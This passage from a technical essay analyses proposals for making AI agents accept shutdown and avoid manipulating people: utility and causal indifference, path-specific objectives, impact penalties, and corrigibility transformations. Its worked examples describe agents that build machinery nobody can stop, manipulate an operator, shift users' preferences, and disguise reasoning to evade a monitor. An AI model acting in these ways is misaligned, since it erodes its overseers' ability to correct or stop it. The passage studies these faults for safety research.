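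This is a path-specific objective with the instruction as the delicate state. It cuts the path from the agent's first decision to the instruction and replaces the real instruction with a fair coin toss. The agent still sees this substitute before its second decision and can respond to it. Its other paths to utility remain intact. No path leads from the first decision to the substitute, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the instruction. Carey and Everitt draw the same diagram for utility indifference, except that the substitute is always "continue".

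Intervening on the instruction gives no information about the lottery draw, so the ticket with the button-pressing device now scores 1, while the safe project scores 50.

### Machinery that obeys the button

In the machinery example, utility indifference cancelled the damage that disobedient machinery does after a button press. Causal indifference counts that damage, so obedient machinery scores 99 + 0 = 99 and disobedient machinery scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. The agent therefore does the extra work to make the machinery obedient.

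Carey and Everitt use a shutdown utility of $-k$ if anything keeps running after a shutdown request and 0 otherwise. Any $k$ above 1 makes the agent build the obedient machinery, but guaranteeing perfect obedience can require a much larger $k$. Their proof sets $k$ above twice the best achievable normal utility divided by the smallest probability with which any disobedient policy fails to shut down. If the best normal utility is 100 and that probability is one in a million, $k$ must exceed 200 million. The agent would then give up its whole task to remove a one-in-a-million risk of failing to stop. A penalty this large also gives it a reason for the endless checking that worried Soares and colleagues.

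The agent also maintains only the part of the mechanism that comes after the instruction. Suppose $H$ is the human's spoken request. If the microphone is broken, the request won't stop the agent, so the agent loses $k$ in the term with $do(H=0)$ and has a reason to repair the microphone. If the designers instead define $H$ as the signal that arrives from the microphone, the intervention supplies the signal even when the microphone is broken, so the agent has no reason to repair it.

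### Bets on not being shut down

With the simple shutdown utility, the causally indifferent agent still accepts the sealed bet that wins one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if someone does. The bet adds one paperclip to the term with $do(H=1)$ and doesn't change the other term, which counts only whether the agent has stopped. For the same reason, the agent prepares to stop before a scheduled shutdown but not to leave things in good order, so it still digs up a road the day before.

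The designers can add such losses to the shutdown utility. The million paperclips then count in full, so the agent refuses the bet. But it weighs wins and losses equally, whatever the real odds. Suppose a press is 99% likely, and a bet wins 3 points if nobody presses and loses 2 if someone does. The agent scores this bet at 3 − 2 = 1 and accepts it, although it loses 1.95 points on average. If a press is only 1% likely, the agent refuses a bet that wins 2 points without a press and loses 3 with one, although that bet gains 1.95 points on average. This is still an improvement, since a utility-indifferent agent would risk any amount.

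The courier example from Audere's impossibility proof gives a similar result. If the agent weights victories by Northland and Southland equally, sending the courier to either country with a bet on that country scores 0.5. Sending him with a bet against the country he visits scores 0.4, because of the fee. The agent therefore bets on the country that the courier will persuade to surrender, and its real expected score is only 0.1, when it could have been 0.8. Other weights only change which of the two countries it picks. Like utility indifference, causal indifference therefore satisfies weak indifference but not sane pure bets.

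Taylor's rule avoids fixed weights by taking the probability of a press from the agent's own behaviour. It uses the right odds for a sealed bet that doesn't affect the button, but it has trouble when the agent's choice does affect the button. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes a game with four actions:

| Action | Does someone press the button? | Utility without a press | Utility with a press |
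|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action satisfies the rule. If the agent always makes ten paperclips, people always press the button, and given a press, the agent would do better to shut down at once. If it always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and given no press, it would do better to make paperclips. The only solution is to toss a fair coin between these two actions. Each then scores 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5, so the agent leaves the button alone. But half the time it shuts down without being asked. The rule also has the courier's employer toss a coin between the two options worth 0.1.

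### Signs of a coming shutdown

Under Taylor's rule, the agent choosing between paperclips and staples ignored the coin that predicted a button press. The commenter who raised this on Taylor's post would like an AI that notices people preparing to shut it down, concludes that its goal is probably wrong, and begins a safe shutdown early to avoid further damage. The formal proposals under discussion didn't produce this behaviour. According to the commenter, Taylor had mentioned a version that does, but it isn't reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would want to replace its own decision rule.

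A causally indifferent agent also ignores warning signs, because its weights are fixed. Suppose engineers are gathering around the controls and there is a 95% chance that they will shut the agent down within the hour. The agent can start a delivery that earns 10 points if it finishes and loses 4 if it has to abandon the goods, and the designers have included this loss in the shutdown utility. The agent scores the delivery at 10 − 4 = 6 and sets off, although the true expectation is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 4 = −3.3.

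A path-specific objective with a policy baseline can avoid this, because its simulation starts with the engineers already at the controls. The agent then scores the delivery at −3.3 and stays where it is. It still gains nothing by influencing the engineers.

But with a policy baseline, the agent may again build the unstoppable machinery. If $w$ is the probability of a press in the simulation, obedient machinery scores $99(1-w)$ and disobedient machinery scores $100(1-w) - 1{,}000w$. The agent builds obedient machinery only if $w$ is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. People may have so little reason to worry about a trusted policy that they would press the button less often than that. Fixed weights keep the agent prepared for a press however unlikely one is, while a policy baseline lets it respond to warning signs. Designers could combine the two by using the simulated probability with a minimum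 value, though the agent would then overestimate the risk of a shutdown whenever a press is less likely than that minimum.

### What the guarantees assume about the human

An obedient agent is safe only if it receives the right instructions. Carey and Everitt therefore introduce vigilance, the condition that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation. If $U$ is now the human's utility, with zero as a neutral level, and $\mathrm{pa}^H$ is what the human knows when giving the instruction, the human is vigilant if

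$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^H\,\right] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\,U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H\,\right] \;\Longrightarrow\; H=0.$$

A person who always asks for shutdown is vigilant, even if some of her requests are unnecessary. Vigilance also depends on what she knows. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of losing her 5 points and a 90% chance of gaining her 1, and only the agent knows which will happen. The plan is worth 0.4 on average, so she can let it proceed and still be vigilant. If the agent told her which case applied, she would stop the harmful plan, raising the average to 0.9. A causally indifferent agent has no reason to tell her, because its score doesn't depend on what she decides.

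Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- it is obedient, so it always stops if an intervention sets the instruction to "shut down";
- it ensures that the human is vigilant;
- it is cautious, which means that shutting it down would leave the human with at least neutral utility on average.

Caution closes a loophole. An agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never turn it off.

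These conditions guarantee that the human does no worse than the neutral level of zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent stops. The human therefore does at least as well overall as if the agent had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would not leave the human below zero.

The guarantee doesn't exclude all manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the cure outweighs the harm. Whether an agent is shutdown instructable also depends on who oversees it, so an agent that is safe with one person may not be safe with another.

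Propositions 16 and 17 of their paper give conditions under which each kind of indifference leads to shutdown instructability, if designers choose a large enough penalty $k$.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Maximizing $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid H=1]$ leaves the human vigilant | Maximizing the causal objective leaves the human vigilant |
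| Caution | Every possible policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious |
| Ability to obey | Every first decision the agent might choose leaves it able to obey | At least one policy is obedient |
| Chance of each instruction | Above zero under every policy | No condition |
| Result | Obeys every request that may actually occur | Also obeys requests that would never occur |

Utility indifference requires a stronger assumption about the ability to obey because the agent won't preserve that ability itself. If the machinery in the earlier example can't be stopped, the agent can't obey later, however large the penalty. A causally indifferent agent avoids choices that would leave it unable to obey, so it only needs some way to remain obedient. Utility indifference also requires both instructions to be possible, because its correction uses averages over cases with a press and cases without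 one. Causal indifference doesn't require this, because an intervention can set an instruction that the human would never give.

Carey and Everitt call an agent weakly obedient if it obeys every request that may actually occur. If an operator never gives instructions on Sundays, a weakly obedient agent could be one that would ignore a Sunday request, so it would ignore her if she changed her habits and made one. The stronger form of obedience requires the agent to obey that request too. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent which is obedient in this stronger sense and ensures vigilance leaves people at least as well off as shutting down would, even if their wishes and behaviour change, as long as they are still vigilant after the change.

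Both propositions assume that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant. Removing the agent's incentive to influence the instruction doesn't guarantee this, and neither method gives the agent a reason to ensure it.

### An operator whom both agents manipulate

Carey and Everitt give an example in which that assumption fails. An AI system first decides whether to manipulate a human operator. The operator then either asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the system decides whether to obey. There is a 50% chance that the operator prefers a shutdown. Without manipulation, the operator asks for a shutdown exactly when they prefer one. If the system manipulates an operator who prefers a shutdown, there is a 50% chance that they let it continue anyway.

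The operator gains 1 point if the system continues when they want it to, loses 3 if it continues when they would prefer a shutdown, and gets 0 if it shuts down.

| What the system does | Continues, as the operator prefers | Continues, though the operator prefers a shutdown | Operator's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Manipulates, obeys | 50% | 25% | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 |
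| Always shuts down | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The payoffs in this table differ from the printed formula, which appears to swap two numbers. Under the printed formula, an operator loses 1 point when the system continues as they wish and 4 when it continues against their wishes. Manipulation would then leave the operator with −1.5 on average, and nobody would have a reason to want the system to continue. The table's payoffs of 1 and −3 match the verbal description and the −1/4 that Carey and Everitt report. The printed rule for the operator's instruction also seems to swap "and" with "or". Carey reprints both formulas unchanged in the 2024 thesis.

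The system's normal utility is 1 point for continuing plus a bonus $\gamma$ for manipulating the operator. Its shutdown utility penalizes it for continuing after a shutdown request. Both agents obey instructions, so neither incurs this penalty. The utility-indifferent agent considers only cases where the operator lets it continue, in which manipulation scores $1+\gamma$ and leaving the operator alone scores 1. The causally indifferent agent compares the same two numbers with the instruction set to "continue", and the other term is 0 either way. Both agents therefore manipulate the operator for any positive $\gamma$, even 0.001. This lowers the operator's expected utility from 0.5 to −0.25, which is worse than if the system had always shut down.

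The first decision affects the score directly through the bonus, which rewards the manipulation. The path through the operator's instruction adds nothing, because both objectives remove it. Carey and Everitt don't specify what the bonus represents. For their chatbot, it could be the extra minutes of conversation that flattery brings today, if flattery also makes users less willing to stop.

An ordinary agent that maximizes the same rewards through every path would also count the higher chance of being allowed to continue. It expects 0.5 points if it leaves the operator alone and $0.75(1+\gamma)$ if it manipulates them, so it manipulates them whenever $\gamma > -1/3$.

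| Bonus for manipulation ($\gamma$) | Ordinary agent | Either kind of indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Leaves the operator alone | Leaves the operator alone |
| −0.1 | Manipulates | Leaves the operator alone |
| 0.1 | Manipulates | Manipulates |

Cutting the path changes the agent's behaviour only if manipulation otherwise lowers its score, by up to a third of a point. If manipulation makes up for that loss in another way, as article B does with its better headline, cutting the path doesn't prevent it.

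Only vigilance fails in this example. The agents stop whenever the operator asks, and shutting them down does no harm, so they would pass a test of whether they obey instructions. The next section discusses Carey and Everitt's proposed algorithm, which makes vigilance an explicit constraint.

### Beyond shutdown

Every path-specific objective shares the manipulation fault, because the example doesn't depend on the delicate state being an instruction. Vigilance also corresponds closely to stability. Propositions 16 and 17 assume that an agent with no aim of influencing the instruction won't spoil the overseer's judgment, much as Farquhar and colleagues assume that actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. Designers have to support both assumptions with evidence about people.

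A path-specific agent also avoids the good-news fault, because its objective sets the delicate state by intervention. But if the baseline gives the wrong probabilities for the delicate state, the agent bets at the wrong odds. For example, the agent that sent ten messages prepared an offer for a user who had already left.

The fix for unstoppable subagents depends more on features specific to shutdown. A shutdown instruction has only two values, and the designers know what the agent should do after each one, so they can write a utility function for each and give both values some weight. A person's tastes or political beliefs can take far too many values for this, and designers often can't say which are good. A path-specific agent with a single default for a user's tastes prepares only for that default.

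The guarantee that the human does at least as well as the neutral level is also specific to shutdown, because it relies on a person stepping in when continuing would be worse. A reader whose opinions change a little every day may never notice anything to object to, and a recommender may offer no instruction she could give to stop the change.

| Fault | Utility indifference | Causal indifference | Path-specific objectives in general |
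|---|---|---|---|
| Makes "no press" good news | Yes | No | No |
| Builds subagents that nobody can stop | Yes | No, if the penalty is large enough | Depends on how likely a press is in the baseline |
| Accepts bad bets on not being shut down | Yes, at any odds | Yes, at any odds if the shutdown utility omits the losses, otherwise at fixed odds | Depends on the baseline |
| Ignores signs of a coming press | Yes | Yes | Not with an accurate policy baseline |
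| Has no reason to keep the overseer informed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the overseer's beliefs or decisions are delicate |
| Manipulates people as a side effect | Possible | Possible | Possible |

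## Can the remaining effects be limited without restoring the incentive?

An agent protects a variable only if harm to that variable lowers the agent's score or breaks one of its constraints. But this also gives the agent an incentive to control the variable, which path-specific objectives remove. Designers can try to choose a penalty or constraint that makes such control harmless, or they can protect people in ways that aren't part of the agent's score.

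### A penalty on changing tastes

In an invented example, a site penalizes its recommender 10 points per unit of change in a user's tastes. A friend is teaching the user to garden, and if the site shows its usual feed, her interest in gardening will rise by 0.3 over the next month. The usual feed earns 10 clicks. A feed full of the cat videos she used to love earns 9 but keeps her tastes as they are.

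| Designers measure change from | Usual feed | Cat videos | What the agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present tastes | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 − 0 = 9 | Cat videos |
| A forecast of her tastes without the agent | 10 − 0 = 10 | 9 − 3 = 6 | Usual feed |

With the first penalty, the agent gives up a click to stop a change the user would have made on their own. Without any penalty, it would have shown the usual feed.

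The forecast solves the problem in this case. The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on her tastes, because the usual feed would score 7 instead of 10 if she had the tastes that the cat videos produce. However, the incentive is now to leave her alone.

A wrong forecast makes the incentive harmful again. Suppose the user joins a gardening club after the designers make the forecast, and her interest would now rise by 0.6. The usual feed scores 10 − 3 = 7. A feed with just enough cat videos to hold the rise to 0.3 gets 9 clicks and no penalty, so the agent chooses that feed to keep her interest at the forecast level. The designers could update the forecast every day, but it would then include changes that the agent had caused.

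### Penalties on side effects

Some methods penalize the agent's impact without requiring designers to list what it might harm. The best known is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. The agent loses points if an action changes how well it could pursue those goals, compared with a baseline action $a_0$ such as doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the reward as

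$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{Scale}(s)}\sum_{i}\left|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|.$$

Here $Q_i$ is the most long-run reward the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal $i$ after an action. The scale is typically the size of these values under the baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

We can apply this to the partisan feed that earns 6 clicks today. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are to get clicks tomorrow on partisan posts and on gardening posts. After the mixed feed, which is the baseline, the agent could get 5 clicks on either. After the partisan feed, it could get 9 on partisan posts and 2 on gardening posts. The changes of 4 and 3 add up to 7, and dividing by the scale of 10 gives a penalty of 0.7$\lambda$.

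An ordinary agent gains 5 clicks from the partisan feed, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 7.1 to stop it. A path-specific agent gains only 1 click, because it gets no credit for the change in tastes, so any $\lambda$ above about 1.4 is enough. Designers who combine the two methods can therefore use a weaker penalty. However, the penalty has to depend on the user's actual tastes, which gives the agent a reason to control them again.

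The formula penalizes increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, this helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. But the penalty also applies to helpful changes. If pulling a person out of the river changes what the agent could achieve on its auxiliary goals, the agent has a reason to leave them there. The method therefore does nothing to prevent harm by omission and may make it worse.

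In simple grid-based simulations, agents trained with this penalty earned their main reward and avoided side effects even though the auxiliary goals were random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that in larger simulations, a single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead. These results don't show whether a penalty based on random goals would detect a change in someone's beliefs. If the agent can pursue every auxiliary goal equally well whatever the user believes, it incurs no penalty for misleading her.

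In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues instead reward the agent for staying able to perform tasks it might receive later. A simple version of this reward could cause the same trouble as the penalty on tastes. If a possible future task is to get clicks on cat videos, the agent has a reason to keep the user from losing interest in cats. Krakovna and colleagues call a reason to prevent such changes an interference incentive, and they say their method doesn't introduce one. They leave extending the method to environments with chance events for future work, and people's tastes depend heavily on chance events, such as meeting a friend who gardens.

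### Penalizing shifts in simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* penalizes shifts in users' preferences directly. The recommender earns the sum of three scores, which value the items users pick by their current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The paper warns that staying close to the original preferences shouldn't be the only aim, because the system would then try "to keep the user preferences static". Combining the scores makes the recommender less dependent on any one imperfect standard.

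The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting at around 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving their preferences there. Users also shift towards preferences they expect the service to satisfy. The table gives average totals over 1,000 runs in which the recommenders trained directly on these users.

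| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans one step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that plans ahead shifts users' preferences so far that they choose items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty keeps their preferences much closer to both references. It also reduces engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which the paper calls slight. The higher sum is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize that sum.

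A real service can't observe preferences, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from recorded lists of items and users' choices. To do this, they had to assume how preferences lead to choices. They trained recommenders on users simulated by this network and tested the recommenders on the original simulated users. The penalized recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36.

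The network estimated the unpenalized recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value, so it underestimated how far that recommender would move users from the two references. It still ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalized ones.

Unlike a path-specific objective, this method can discourage influence that arises as a by-product. If a popular article also radicalizes readers, their original preferences may count against it. The method can also discourage a recommender from introducing people to something they would come to value. The researchers acknowledge that it will penalize some safe changes and that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The results are not guaranteed to carry over to real users.

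### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues ask whether a better objective could avoid this conflict. They compare eight and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | What it uses to judge each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Ignores people's earlier objections |
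| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Preferences they would have had without the system | Can still change people, and gives no credit for improving on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, which must develop as they would without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and can still favour influence |
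| Privileged reward | Preferences the designers consider correct | Requires designers to choose, and can still lead people away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Clickbait shows why short-sighted systems don't avoid harmful influence. It gets clicks immediately but reduces users' trust in the site over time, and an agent that plans only one step ahead ignores that later effect.

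ParetoUD comes closest to protecting people without choosing which of their preferences are right. The system may influence someone only if the results are at least as good as inaction, judged by every set of preferences the person could have. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. If no influence meets the condition, the system does nothing.

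Each time Bob is shown conspiracy theories, the reward is −100 under his original preferences and +100 under a believer's. An agent that maximizes real-time reward over three days accepts −100 on the first day to gain a total of 200 over the next two. ParetoUD forbids showing them even once, because that would be worse than inaction under Bob's original preferences.

But the same numbers could describe a course that Bob dislikes at first and later values, and ParetoUD would forbid that too. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing only the story behind the numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so the right objective may not follow from the formal model. Someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, since people manage to help each other without having solved the problem.

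### Constraints instead of penalties

An agent will accept a penalty if the reward for doing so is large enough, but it can't trade away a constraint. Carey and Everitt therefore propose an algorithm that treats their three conditions for shutdown as constraints. The agent maximizes its reward $R$ subject to

$$P^{\pi}(C=0)=1,\qquad P^{\pi}(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\geq 0.$$

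From left to right, the three constraints require vigilance, obedience and caution, where $C=0$ means that the human is vigilant. The algorithm returns a policy that meets all three if one exists. In the operator example, manipulation sometimes destroys vigilance, so the algorithm rejects it however large the bonus is.

The constraint on vigilance protects the operator's judgment by giving the agent a reason to control it. Suppose an operator overlooks one dangerous plan in a hundred. The agent isn't allowed to carry on as before, because the constraint requires vigilance with probability one. It could explain its plans more clearly, but it could also frighten her into rejecting anything she doubts, since a person who asks for shutdown more often than necessary still counts as vigilant. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent could manipulate someone into being vigilant if other benefits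 outweighed the harm. An agent can also satisfy the constraint by always shutting down, because the operator then has no chance to miss a necessary shutdown.

Carey and Everitt admit a more basic difficulty, which is that designers would need the human's true utility function to check either vigilance or caution, because both depend on it. If designers had that function, they could build an agent that maximized it, and there would be much less need for instructions. People want agents they can correct because designers may get the utility function wrong.

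They suggest approximations instead. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, or designers could train the agent to describe its consequences in detail. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might detect lies. For caution, they suggest two existing methods, attainable utility preservation and future tasks. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases because requiring certainty is so strict. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but shutdown can be hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents.

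### Separate terms for honesty, impact and the off switch

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces a single reward with five terms in order of priority:

- deference, which rewards the agent for waiting for approval before it acts;
- access to the off switch, which penalizes any change in the expected chance that the switch works;
- truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise;
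- low impact, measured by a form of attainable utility preservation;
- the task itself.

Each safety term has a weight large enough to outweigh the terms below it. Suppose task utility ranges from −10 to 10 and the weights, from top to bottom, are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1. A lie lowers the total score by 2 × 60 = 120 points. The two lower terms could raise it by at most 50 + 20 = 70, so lying always lowers the total score.

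The impact term constrains the agent less firmly. It ranges from 0 to −1, so an impact of 0.1 subtracts 5 points, while the task can add up to 20. With these weights, only impacts above 0.4 always subtract more than the task can add. Nayebi's proof requires larger weights to exclude smaller impacts, which is a problem for influence that builds up in tiny steps.

These terms address several problems that indifference leaves unsolved. They give the agent reasons to keep the off switch working and not to deceive its overseer, and any agent it creates inherits the same five terms. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that under the best policy the agent waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells the truth. If the agent has learned the terms imperfectly, the bound on the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the error. The proof that people benefit still assumes that shutdown is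 harmless and that the human is vigilant, even though side effects may damage the human's judgment.

The truthfulness term doesn't make the agent informative. An agent that says nothing gets the maximum score on it, and so does one that mentions only the true facts that favour its plan. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which means saying what one believes. Developers can't observe an agent's beliefs directly, so they may reward true answers in the hope of getting honest ones. But this would penalize an agent for honestly reporting a mistaken belief.

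The proof for longer tasks has a much narrower scope than the one for a single decision. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed

$$2B_{\max}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before, and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest weighted task score. The margin for low impact can't exceed that term's own weight. Since this is the smallest of the four safety weights, it is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, so the agent must care less than a ninth as much about the next step as about the present one. Raising the weights doesn't help, because that raises $B_{\max}$ too.

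The multi-step guarantee of benefit is even narrower. As printed, it applies when the lowest expected task utility is at least the highest possible task utility, so the two must be equal and the formula allows no error. Nayebi suggests ways to build each term with current language models but presents no experiments. Nayebi also notes that the signals for honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, and that agents working for hours would need richer data.

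### Making an agent accept changes to its goal

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* deals with a narrower problem, an agent that resists changes to its goal, including shutdown. In its example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If designers penalize the agent for refusing a request, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting one, it loops back over the tile to trigger a request.

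Hudson first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend time on the button. The new goal then gives each action the value it would have if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent looks only at this immediate score. With invented numbers and a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
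| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one arrives. Hudson proves that the method makes nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance, provided that the original goal places no value on its own survival. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. The method discourages the agent from blocking updates only if blocking them has at least a small disadvantage for the agent. An extension of the method also makes any agents that the first one creates corrigible.

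The method relies on the original goal for vigilance and caution, so it doesn't limit influence that arises as a by-product. In Carey and Everitt's example, the operator's request wouldn't affect the score, and any positive bonus would still lead the agent to manipulate the operator. The agent also evaluates its plans as if it will keep running, so it would still start a month of roadworks the day before a scheduled shutdown.

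In Hudson's grid experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, and the transformation prevented this. In another experiment, language models given the idea in their prompt became much less likely to disguise their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. This result shows that instructions can change a model's behaviour, but the researchers didn't train the models on the new goal.

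### Protecting people outside the agent's score

Designers can also make the delicate state more stable by changing the agent's surroundings. Suppose the news site always prints a rebuttal beside article B. The path-specific agent still shows B when B has the better headline, but the risk of radicalizing the reader falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

An ordinary agent would have a reason to undermine the rebuttal, because the rebuttal would lower B's expected clicks from 1.27 to 1.19. The path-specific agent would lose nothing, so in this respect removing the incentive makes other safeguards easier to maintain. But if the rebuttal also distracted readers from clicking on B today, both agents would gain by getting rid of it, so the designers need to keep rebuttals out of the agent's control.

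Causal influence diagrams can help designers decide where to put such safeguards. Everitt and colleagues suggest using them to find which "influence points need extra protection". To guard against by-products, designers have to consider every variable the agent's decision can affect, including those with no path to its reward.

This approach depends on knowing what makes people harder to influence by accident, and Farquhar and colleagues don't test ways of increasing stability. A typed confirmation protects a repository because deletion happens at a single, known moment, but tastes change gradually, so designers would have to limit exposure over time, for instance by capping how often a site repeats a topic. In the cats and pandas example, a cap that forced the site to alternate between the two would have reduced the change in the user's interests by about two thirds.
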